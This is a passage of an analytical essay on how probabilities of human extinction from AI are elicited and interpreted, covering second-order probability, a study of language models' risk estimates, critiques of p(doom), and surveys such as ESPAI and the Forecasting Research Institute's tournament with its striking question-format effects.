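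The probabilities in the distribution could describe physical chances. On this reading, 1% is the chance of extinction if alignment is easy, and 50% is the chance if it is hard. But someone who thinks the present already determines the outcome would have to put all the weight on 0% and 100%.

The inner probability could instead be the output of a model, such as a calculation that multiplies the probabilities of several steps towards catastrophe. Varying the inputs produces a spread of outputs, which reflects the person's doubts about the inputs but not the possibility that the model omits a route to extinction. The inner probability could also be the credence the person would hold after more thought, such as a week of reading. The weights would then represent how likely they think they are to arrive at each credence.

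Pearl explains why the inner probability can't just be the person's present credence. If a credence is like the reading on a mental thermometer, a second-order credence seems to need another thermometer to measure the first. He adopts de Finetti's solution, in which people are unsure of a probability when it depends on other facts, which Pearl calls contingencies, that could well be true and would change it substantially. In his example, a coin made in a dishonest gambler's basement has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. The probability of heads is 50%, as for any ordinary coin, but a confession from the gambler could change it.

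De Finetti warned that we can produce any spread we like by choosing the contingencies to suit. Suppose a hidden bell will ring if and only if an ordinary coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would move your credence in heads to 100%, and silence would move it to 0%, but knowing about the bell doesn't make you less sure that 50% is right for now. Pearl's remedy is to count only the possible causes of an event and the other possible causes of whatever we have observed, and to exclude the event's consequences, such as the bell ringing.

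Without such a rule, our researcher could honestly give several distributions for extinction. If we ask about the difficulty of alignment, she puts 80% of the weight on 1% and 20% on 50%. If we ask what she would think after a weekend of reading, she might spread the weight between 8% and 14%. If we ask what a clairvoyant would answer, she puts 89.2% on 0% and 10.8% on 100%. All three can have a mean of 10.8%, so a survey that asks for a distribution has to specify what the inner probability refers to.

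### What the spread implies about research

Distributions with the same mean can also differ in how valuable further information would be. Suppose extinction would destroy 100 units of value, and a government can remove the risk entirely with a precaution that uses up 5 units. If the probability of extinction is 10.8%, the government should take the precaution.

Suppose research could first establish whether alignment is easy or hard. With 80% probability, the government would learn that it is easy, skip the precaution and accept an expected loss of 1 unit. With 20% probability, it would learn that alignment is hard and pay the 5 units for the precaution. Its average cost would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 units, so the research is worth up to 3.2 units. If research could only move the probability to somewhere between 8% and 14%, the government would buy the precaution whatever the researchers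 found, so the research would be worth nothing for this decision.

A wide spread doesn't guarantee that research will help, because researchers may not be able to discover the missing fact in time. Pearl discusses David Spiegelhalter's example of a patient who, going by the clinic's records, has a 10% chance of stomach cancer. A doctor might want to ask many questions before ordering an endoscopy. After asking them, the doctor might order one even though the probability is still 10%. Pearl adds a patient who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor can be certain that further questions won't change the 10%, but this doesn't make the 10% more trustworthy. Similarly, a researcher can be very unsure how hard alignment is and still expect another year of study to leave her estimate almost unchanged.

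### Savage's endless hierarchy

Savage accepted that people feel surer of some probabilities than of others, and regretted that his theory didn't make this idea precise. Imagine someone who considers all 32 possible sequences of five coin tosses equally likely, but also thinks at least four heads is more likely than heads on the first two tosses. These opinions conflict, because if the sequences are equally likely, the probabilities are 6/32 and 8/32. Most people would keep the first opinion and give up the second, but nothing in the theory requires this choice. Savage was somewhat tempted to explain the difference in sureness with second-order probabilities, but he saw serious difficulties.

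Max Woodbury had pointed out one of the difficulties to him. Once a person has put weights on several probabilities, they can take the weighted mean, which then serves as the single number that the weights were supposed to improve on. The other difficulty was that second-order probabilities seemed to lead inescapably to "an endless hierarchy". If our researcher is unsure about the 1% and the 50%, she may also be unsure about the 80% and the 20%. She could put weights on those, but then she could doubt the new weights too.

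She can still reach an answer despite the hierarchy. If she gives equal weight to 70% and 90% as the probability that alignment is easy, the average is 80% and her overall probability is still 10.8%. Peijnenburg and Atkinson (2011), in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities*, argue that even infinitely many levels are compatible with a definite probability at the bottom. In *Biased coins* (2014), they use a model of coin-making machines to show that such a series can converge.

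Suppose each claim in a chain is 90% likely if the claim above it is true and 20% likely if that claim is false. Raising the top claim's probability from 0% to 100% raises the probability of the claim ten levels below by less than three percentage points, because the effect shrinks by a factor of 0.7 at each level and 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.028. As the chain gets longer, the probability of the bottom claim converges to two thirds, whatever probability we assign to the top one.

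This answers the worry that the hierarchy is incoherent, but Savage also thought it would make the theory less realistic, and few people have opinions about the tenth level of a hierarchy. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) describes a dilemma about where the hierarchy stops. If it stops at exact weights, we can ask why someone unsure of the probabilities should be certain of the weights. If it stops at vague weights, the person ends up with a range again.

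Kyburg avoids the regress by treating the weights as ordinary credences. "There is a 20% chance that alignment is hard" is an opinion about alignment, so it needn't be an opinion about another opinion. He concludes that second-order probabilities "have nothing to contribute conceptually", because we can always replace them with a joint distribution over the events and the hypotheses. This seems to be an improvement for extinction estimates. Our researcher can give a 20% chance that alignment is hard, and put the risk of extinction at 50% if it is and 1% if it isn't. Somebody who disagrees with her then knows which of the three numbers to argue about, which they wouldn't learn from a curve over percentages.

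### Refusing to take the average

Woodbury's objection assumes that people should act on the mean, which the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin reject. Weirich describes their alternative in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*. A person starts with every objective probability that the evidence doesn't rule out and ranks these by reliability, which depends on how much evidence supports each one. They drop the values below some threshold of reliability, then apply the worst-case rule to the rest. The more willing they are to risk dropping the correct value, the higher they set the threshold.

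Suppose the precaution against extinction costs 15 units instead of 5. Using our researcher's mean, the expected cost of doing nothing is 10.8 units, so the government shouldn't buy the precaution. Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, if 50% is reliable enough to keep, the worst expected cost of doing nothing is 50 units, so the government should buy it. If 50% isn't reliable enough, only 1% remains and the government should do nothing. People who follow this rule therefore need to know more than the mean, even for a one-off decision.

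Weirich admires the proposal but questions the rule. The rule lets people choose how much risk of excluding the correct probability they will accept, but then requires them to be cautious about outcomes. The choice it recommends can also depend on how finely we divide the possible states of the world, unless we describe the outcomes so fully that their value no longer depends on further probabilities.

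Weirich himself suggests keeping expected utility and counting the unreliability as part of the outcome. A person who dislikes betting on an urn with an unknown mixture of balls gets less out of that bet, whether they win or lose, because they had to take a risk they dislike. This explains, without a worst-case rule, why people usually prefer the urn with a known mixture. The drawback is that we can make almost any choice look like maximising expected utility if we can add a dislike of risk to any outcome. On both accounts, we can't predict what a person will choose from their mean of 10.8% alone.

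### What 241 language models answered

Kauk (2026) used a simple format to collect this kind of uncertainty from language models instead of researchers. In the November study, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk gave 241 models from 33 developers the main extinction question from Grace and colleagues. Each model had to give a "best estimate" of the probability, and lower and upper bounds such that it was "90% confident the probability lies between them".

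Fixing the confidence at 90% makes the widths of different answers easier to compare, but two bounds don't show how a respondent distributes weight between them. The prompt also didn't define "the probability" inside the bounds, and "best estimate" is ambiguous. A respondent with our researcher's opinions could give 1% or 10.8% as a best estimate, with bounds of 1% and 50% in either case.

At their default settings, the models gave a median estimate of 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The middle 90% of the ESPAI researchers had answered between 0% and 70%. Both ranges measure disagreement between respondents. They would be the same whether every respondent was certain of their number or thought it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

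Kauk's bounds measure the uncertainty within each answer, which can grow while the disagreement between models shrinks. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. Yet newer models expressed more uncertainty, since their upper bounds tended to be higher and their lower bounds did not clearly differ.

Kauk also asked each model the same question five times at every available reasoning setting. On a scale where 1 means that repeated answers are identical, the reliability of a single estimate was 0.54. Nearly half of the variation in single answers therefore came from differences between runs of the same model at the same setting, which makes one answer a rather poor guide to the next. Averaging five runs raised the reliability to 0.85.

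More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates but widened the range around them, mostly by raising the upper bound. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised the upper bound by 2.7 percentage points, while turning reasoning off lowered it by 1.5 points and raised the lower bound by 0.5 points. If more weight moves to high probabilities and nothing else changes, the mean rises. The best estimates may have hardly changed because the models were giving something closer to a typical value than a mean, or because weight also shifted elsewhere in ways the two bounds don't capture.

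The close agreement on 10% is weak evidence about the risk itself. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect training data that includes published polls, and choices developers made in aligning the models. If so, the 241 answers are not really separate judgments, because the models learned from much of the same material.

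## The case against asking for a probability

After Hubinger's post, several writers objected to his giving any number at all. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, joked that anyone who finds the subject too tangled can "just make up a number". Wright (2026) made the same objection in his title, *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign".

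Critics object that a percent sign makes a researcher's hunch look like a finding. De Finetti would have agreed that the estimate was a hunch, since he thought every probability was somebody's opinion.

### No past cases, no model and no track record

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask how a forecaster could persuade a sceptic that a probability is right.

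A forecaster could estimate a probability by counting past cases, as car insurers do with the accident records of similar drivers. Statisticians call such a group of similar cases a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of them shows whether anybody can build superintelligent AI or keep control of it.

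The forecaster could also calculate the risk from a trusted model. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know roughly how much rarer impacts become as size increases, so they can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. But AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

Without either of these, the forecaster could point to a record of successful predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show how little this would help. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million risk. If they forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure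 that the honest one scored better on a standard scoring formula. If they forecast the same events, it would take roughly 100,000, which is still far too many to be practical.

Without any of these checks, estimates vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median was 3% among these experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record in forecasting other things.

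All this is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement of the danger, but it doesn't show that Hubinger misreported his belief. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom based on the probability of a unique event, though they don't object in principle to giving one.

### A question that brings its own threat

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 ESPAI survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some asked people to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task.

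That assumption can make a large difference. Suppose a researcher thinks such a machine has a 20% chance of ever being built, and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it is. She should answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine exists, but her probability that it will be built and cause extinction is 2%. But ESPAI's main extinction question doesn't include the assumption, so it can't explain the median of 5%.

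Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without giving a mechanism or a date, or saying what the AI could do. A respondent may reasonably infer from such a question that experts consider extinction a real possibility.

AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It also reports that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have quit in protest. But respondents who finished could still have got the idea of extinction from the survey.

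The median estimate among respondents who had given the subject little thought was 5%. AI Impacts takes this as evidence that activists didn't inflate the result, but Dietterich could take it as evidence that people will answer 5% about something they have hardly considered. Both readings are fair, and experiments show that the wording of a question affects the answers.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carry out "a careful risk analysis", and the survey didn't ask them to back up their predictions. A lack of careful analysis could make the answers too low as well as too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were the least worried.

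### Borrowed authority

A rain forecast is based on physics and long records, but Shendruk argues that a famous researcher's p(doom) is based only on the researcher's reputation, and that averaging many such numbers just produces another baseless number. She is right that averaging doesn't correct a mistake everyone has made, because it helps only when people's errors differ enough to cancel out.

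Her essay also shows how easily a number loses its qualifications. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", and Shendruk changed this to "by 2030", which is less than half as long. Her argument that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have always been wrong is weaker, because anyone alive to check such predictions will find that they have all failed, however large the risk was.

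A precise-looking number can also mean different things to different people. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times higher than any estimate they would call optimistic. They think experts express vague fears as numbers, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

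A speaker can reduce this problem by calling the number a guess, as Hinton did, or by giving a range. Headline writers may drop the qualification, as they can with any qualified statement.

Shendruk and van Erven also fear that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Shendruk cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. This objection would apply equally to warnings without numbers. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, said that reducing extinction risk should be "a global priority" but gave no probability.

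### Asking researchers what worries them most

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that surveys of probabilities "mask the uncertainty and diversity" normal in science. Their team at University College London instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and left a blank for the answer.

In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 researchers. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, 5,318 finished it and 4,260 were in the final analysis. The open question received 3,718 answers. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading them as the main coder. The team had tried automated sorting but found that coding by hand captured more of the range of concerns. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so the topics' shares add up to more than 100%.

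| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% for existential risk, about 126 people, doesn't include everyone worried about the outcomes in the ESPAI question, which combines extinction with disempowerment. Adding the codes for disempowerment and for alignment and control raises the share to 8.4%, or less if some answers received more than one of these codes. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of a catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, but few gave details. One of them dismissed the idea of a rogue superintelligence.

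Researchers' concerns varied with their opinions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey left undefined. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10%.

The open question reveals a variety of concerns that no question about extinction could, but it doesn't show how uncertain each person is. Somebody who wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" might have put the chance at 1% or at 90%. ESPAI's full results do show wide disagreement about the probability, which is hidden only when people quote the median alone. AI Impacts has since published the 2024 round, and the full title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

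Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, considers the UCL survey's methods worse than her own in most relevant ways. In the FAQ, she compares its 4% response rate with ESPAI's 15%. But the 4% includes only people in the final analysis, while the 15% includes everyone who entered any answer. The closest UCL equivalent to the 15% is the 7.6% who started the survey. For people who reached the end, the rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for ESPAI. ESPAI's response rate was therefore two or three times UCL's, rather than almost four times.

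Grace also objects that the UCL team chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't check, doesn't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure bias from nonresponse, and excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. But the bias would have to be very large to overturn their main result. If people whose main worry was existential risk had been half as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be 6.6% instead of 3.4%.

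### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

If 1,000 researchers all thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 95% chance of causing mass unemployment, and all worried more about unemployment, their median probability of extinction would be 5%, but none of them would name extinction as their main worry. If they instead gave extinction a 0.1% chance and thought nothing else could go wrong, all of them might name it.

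What worries people most depends on how soon they expect something to happen and how bad it would be, as well as on its probability. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns for 2025 to 2030, but twentieth by severity. The comparison is imperfect because experts rated severity only for risks in their own field.

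Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far in answering whether AI researchers are concerned about extinction, because researchers whose main worry is something else may still be concerned about it. Karanam does add that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI.

The two surveys are still somewhat hard to reconcile. More than a third of ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. We might expect a person who really believes this to worry about it more than about hype or bias. Perhaps these respondents think it is far off, or the two surveys reached different kinds of people. But many of the percentages may also play little part in how these researchers think about AI. If, as Ramsey held, belief is what we are prepared to act on, that would be a reason to doubt that the percentages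 express beliefs. Asking the same people both questions would help to settle this.

### Grace's defence of guessing

Grace's FAQ for AI Impacts gives two reasons to ask researchers for guesses, even unreliable ones. One is that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that it is false, even if the respondents are terrible forecasters, because the claim was about their opinions. The answers of the 126 people in the UCL survey also refute it, though none of them gave a percentage. If respondents meant their answers, ESPAI also shows that concern extends well beyond a small group.

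Grace's other reason is that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". If a precaution costs 5 units and extinction would cost 100, a government that rejects the precaution is acting as if it would reduce the risk by less than five percentage points, even if nobody states that estimate. She would rather have the guesses of many fairly well-informed people than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She also says that policymakers should treat the survey's numbers as rough estimates and respond with more dedicated analysis, which is close to what Dietterich wants.

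Narayanan and Kapoor would instead have governments choose policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk is negligible. One reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, points out that "negligible" is also a forecast, and a vague one. So is Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. If the lack of past cases rules out an estimate of "10%", it should also rule out confident statements in words.

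Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, also argues that numbers let us follow how opinions change. The site's combined forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February, settling the question within weeks. But extinction can't settle a question in this way, because nobody would be left to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

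The lack of past cases, models and track records therefore counts against using any number or range as a measurement of the risk. If someone formed a belief only because they were asked a question, changing the format won't make it an opinion they already held. The complaints about false authority and hidden disagreement are easier to answer. A researcher can say that the number is a guess and explain the reasoning behind it, and a survey can publish all the answers instead of one average.

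Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised a problem that applies to most published estimates. The risk from AI depends on what people do about it, so "10%" could mean 10% if companies carry on as they are, or 10% after allowing for the precautions governments will take once they are frightened. Someone who expects strong precautions might give a low number and still think those precautions are urgently needed. An estimate such as "20% without new safety rules and 5% with them" would be more useful, even if both numbers were guesses.

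## Whether the question format creates the number

Critics of extinction estimates suspect that many survey respondents have no number in mind until they are asked for one. If so, asking differently could produce a very different number. The most striking evidence comes from a survey of college graduates that accompanied a forecasting tournament.

This was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which ended with the median estimates of AI extinction risk given earlier, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among skilled forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and experts on dangers such as AI and nuclear weapons. There were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters.

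How much the two groups converged depends on whether we compare their answers by difference or by ratio. In the first, private round, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. The gap later fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median only fell from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. According to a comment on the announcement, about half of the experts dropped out along the way, so some of the change may not reflect anyone changing their mind.

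Later events haven't shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025 and finds that the groups did about equally well overall. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening, and skill at those doesn't show that someone can tell a risk of 0.38% from one of 0.0038%.

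### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute put the same extinction questions to 912 college graduates. Ezra Karger, its research director, discusses the results in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates' median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger first wondered whether his team had learned anything by asking the experts.

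His team then went back to people from the same sample. This time it showed them ten events with known probabilities and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The examples included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median percentage | The same figure as "1 in X" | Median "1 in X" answer, after the examples | Ratio |
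|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the second set of answers, the chance of human extinction this century is lower than a random baby's chance of becoming president. But the median for AI hardly changed relative to the median for all causes, going from two fifths of it in the first survey to half in the second. The graduates seem to have had almost no fixed view of how large any of these dangers is, though their view of how AI compares with the others was fairly steady.

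The lower answers aren't necessarily the sincere ones. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year, and a species that faced this risk every year would last more than a billion years on average. The graduates also estimated the year in which humans would die out, and their median answer was 2500. If the yearly risk is constant and there is a 50% chance of extinction by 2500, the chance by 2100 is about 11%, roughly twice their percentage answer and more than a million times their "1 in X" answer. But people may be reluctant to write a year like 40,000,000, so this question could have influenced their answers too.

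### What changed between the two surveys

The main changes in the second survey were the "1 in X" format and the ten examples. The respondents had also answered the questions once before. So we can't tell what caused the drop.

The examples may have acted as anchors, which are numbers or examples in a question that pull answers towards them. Somebody who has just read about lightning and presidents may infer that the survey is about very unlikely events and choose a low number. Karger's team later removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number that was left. They may have had no idea of the probability, or meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me". Karger isn't sure how to interpret these answers.

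The percentage format could also anchor answers, because people tend to think of whole numbers from 1 to 99. One commenter on the tournament announcement pointed out that we usually see "1 in X" used for lotteries and percentages used for events like elections. A person who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds.

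Some respondents may also have misunderstood the format. Schneider and colleagues warn that readers can mistake a larger X in "1 in X" for a larger risk, and so think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who made this mistake would have written a larger X to express more worry.

An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Each person would answer only once.

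| | No examples | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Percentage** | Used in the first survey (5%) | Not tried |
| **"1 in X"** | Not tried | Used in the second survey (1 in 15 million) |

If people who see the examples but answer in percentages also give tiny numbers, the examples are enough to cause the drop, and if people who fill in "1 in X" without any examples do so, the format is enough. Both could contribute. If each change alone made the median 100 times smaller, we would expect the two together to make it 10,000 times smaller, which leaves a further factor of 75 to explain. That could arise because an example is easier to copy when it has the same form as the answer.

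The examples would have to match the format, so the percentage group would read that the chance of dying from lightning is 0.0003%. To agree with the second survey's median, someone in this group would have to type 0.0000067%. Many people might not type all those zeros, which is one reason Schneider and colleagues think frequencies may work better than percentages for risks below 1%.

It would also help to vary the examples. Another commenter suggested giving one group percentages with the original examples of tiny probabilities, and another group "1 in X" with more ordinary examples, such as rolling a five on a die (1 in 6) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the second group's answers clustered around 1 in 100, we would know that people were basing their answers on the last example in the list.

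Finally, the researchers could show people their own answers in both formats and let them revise. If someone writes 5%, sees that this is 1 in 20 and keeps it, we have better reason to believe they mean 5%.

### Whether experts would move as far

Commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, an employee of the institute said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

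A critic agreed, but replied that the effect could be much smaller than a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude and still matter. If the change of format and examples lowered the experts' answers by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. Both groups would then consider extinction from AI extremely unlikely, and the disagreement between them would almost disappear. These factors are guesses, and nobody has measured the real ones.

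Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, announced plans to study how to ask about very small probabilities. They wanted to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging such events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. One reader suggested asking for the order of magnitude first (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, for example) and then narrowing it down. This would avoid steering people towards whole percentages and wouldn't require a list of examples, although the choice of ranges could still influence their answers.

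By September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the "1 in X" question on superforecasters or experts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a large experiment on low probabilities, led by Pavel Atanasov. After a few hundred responses, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate forecasts than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up. A search found no published study that repeated the extinction experiment with superforecasters or experts.

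During the interview, Karger showed how an example can improve an answer. He asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. The example raised her estimate, so examples of rare events don't always push answers down. It helped because she knew something about how stings compare with lightning, whereas few people have a similar basis for comparing lightning with the end of humanity.

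### Grace's four replies

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace considers whether AI researchers who answer "5%" really mean something far smaller, such as 0.0001%. She thinks this is unlikely, for four reasons.

A researcher whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but this hardly affects the averages. In the earlier example of ten researchers, changing the two answers of 1% to zero would leave the median at 5% and lower the mean only from 16.2% to 16%.

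This is a good reply to the idea that respondents are rounding. It is less convincing if they have no real guess to round and choose 5% because it sounds small but not dismissive. The college graduates' answers suggest this is possible, because their median was also 5%, not 0% or 1%, and they later answered 1 in 15 million.

Grace also asks what answers of 10% or 50%, which many researchers gave, would mean if 5% meant less than 1%. She argues that it would be strange if these higher answers were all confused attempts to write tiny numbers. It would also be strange, she says, if many researchers truly believed in risks above 10% but hardly any believed in risks around 5%.

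The second possibility is not so strange if AI experts fall into two polarised camps. Even so, Grace's argument supports an important ESPAI result, that a large share of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. That share would be the same even if everyone who answered 5% or less had meant zero. In the ten-researcher example, this assumption would lower the median from 5% to 0%, but the mean would only fall to 14.5%. So doubts about what "5%" means affect the median, the popular headline figure, the most.

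Her third reply is that, as far as she knows, the enormous drop has appeared only once, and that we would still have to ask whether the lower answers were more reliable. She seems right to question their reliability, since they imply that our species is implausibly safe. But the lack of other examples would carry more weight if other researchers had looked for the effect and failed to find it. Without such attempts, the single result is still weak evidence that the effect is general.

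Finally, Grace argues that if people settled on much lower numbers after seeing examples of rare events, those who have thought more about AI should give lower estimates, because they have had more time to come across such examples. In ESPAI, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of the other researchers.

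This seems to be the weakest of the four. People who read about AI risk will see far more percentages from other worried people than statistics about lightning, and those percentages could also anchor their estimates. People who already find AI alarming may also spend more time thinking about it. Grace's comparison suggests that 5% is not just a first reaction that disappears on reflection, but it can't show how those thoughtful researchers would fill in a "1 in X" blank.

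### Three wordings of the extinction question

Grace and colleagues provide better evidence about smaller changes, because in 2023 they randomly assigned each researcher one of the three versions of the extinction question.

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
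| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

These answers are close together, especially compared with a survey in which the median changed by a factor of 750,000, but they are not quite consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should get a probability no higher than the first, but its median was twice as high. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, and the 2023 difference in means is larger than chance would normally produce with this many respondents.

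Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. Some researchers may also have read the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI, which would justify a higher answer. The median doubled, while the mean rose by only a fifth. The doubling exaggerates the difference because people favour round numbers, and when many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

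The hundred-year deadline made surprisingly little difference. Researchers may believe that nearly all of the danger lies in the next century, or they may not have paid much attention to the deadline. Deadlines can matter a lot to people who think about them at length. In a later project, Karger's team brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI or sceptical of the danger. The sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but a 30% chance of a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years. The worried group gave 25% and 40%, so most of the disagreement between the groups was about this century.

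In a fourth, related question, ESPAI respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100% between possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. If anything, we would expect a higher mean than in the other versions, because respondents were assuming very capable AI and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. The format may explain the lower mean, because a person who wants to put 90% on the worst outcome has to notice that this leaves only 10% for all the others.

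### Years, tasks and occupations

The format had a larger effect when ESPAI asked about dates. Half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. The other half saw fixed probabilities and gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. A person with settled beliefs should describe the same curve of probability over time either way.

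One of these milestones was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who saw fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of this within 17 years, while people who saw fixed years expected a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight both equally, which gives the published forecast of 2047. Fixed probabilities alone would have given a date of about 2040, and fixed years alone about 2057.

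This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year change that made the news, when the combined forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That change is still credible, because both surveys used the same mixture of formats and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than 2060.

The wording of the milestone mattered even more. Other respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans. Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later than the forecast for every *task*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The same two questions also produced a gap of more than 60 years in 2016 and one of 104 years in 2022.

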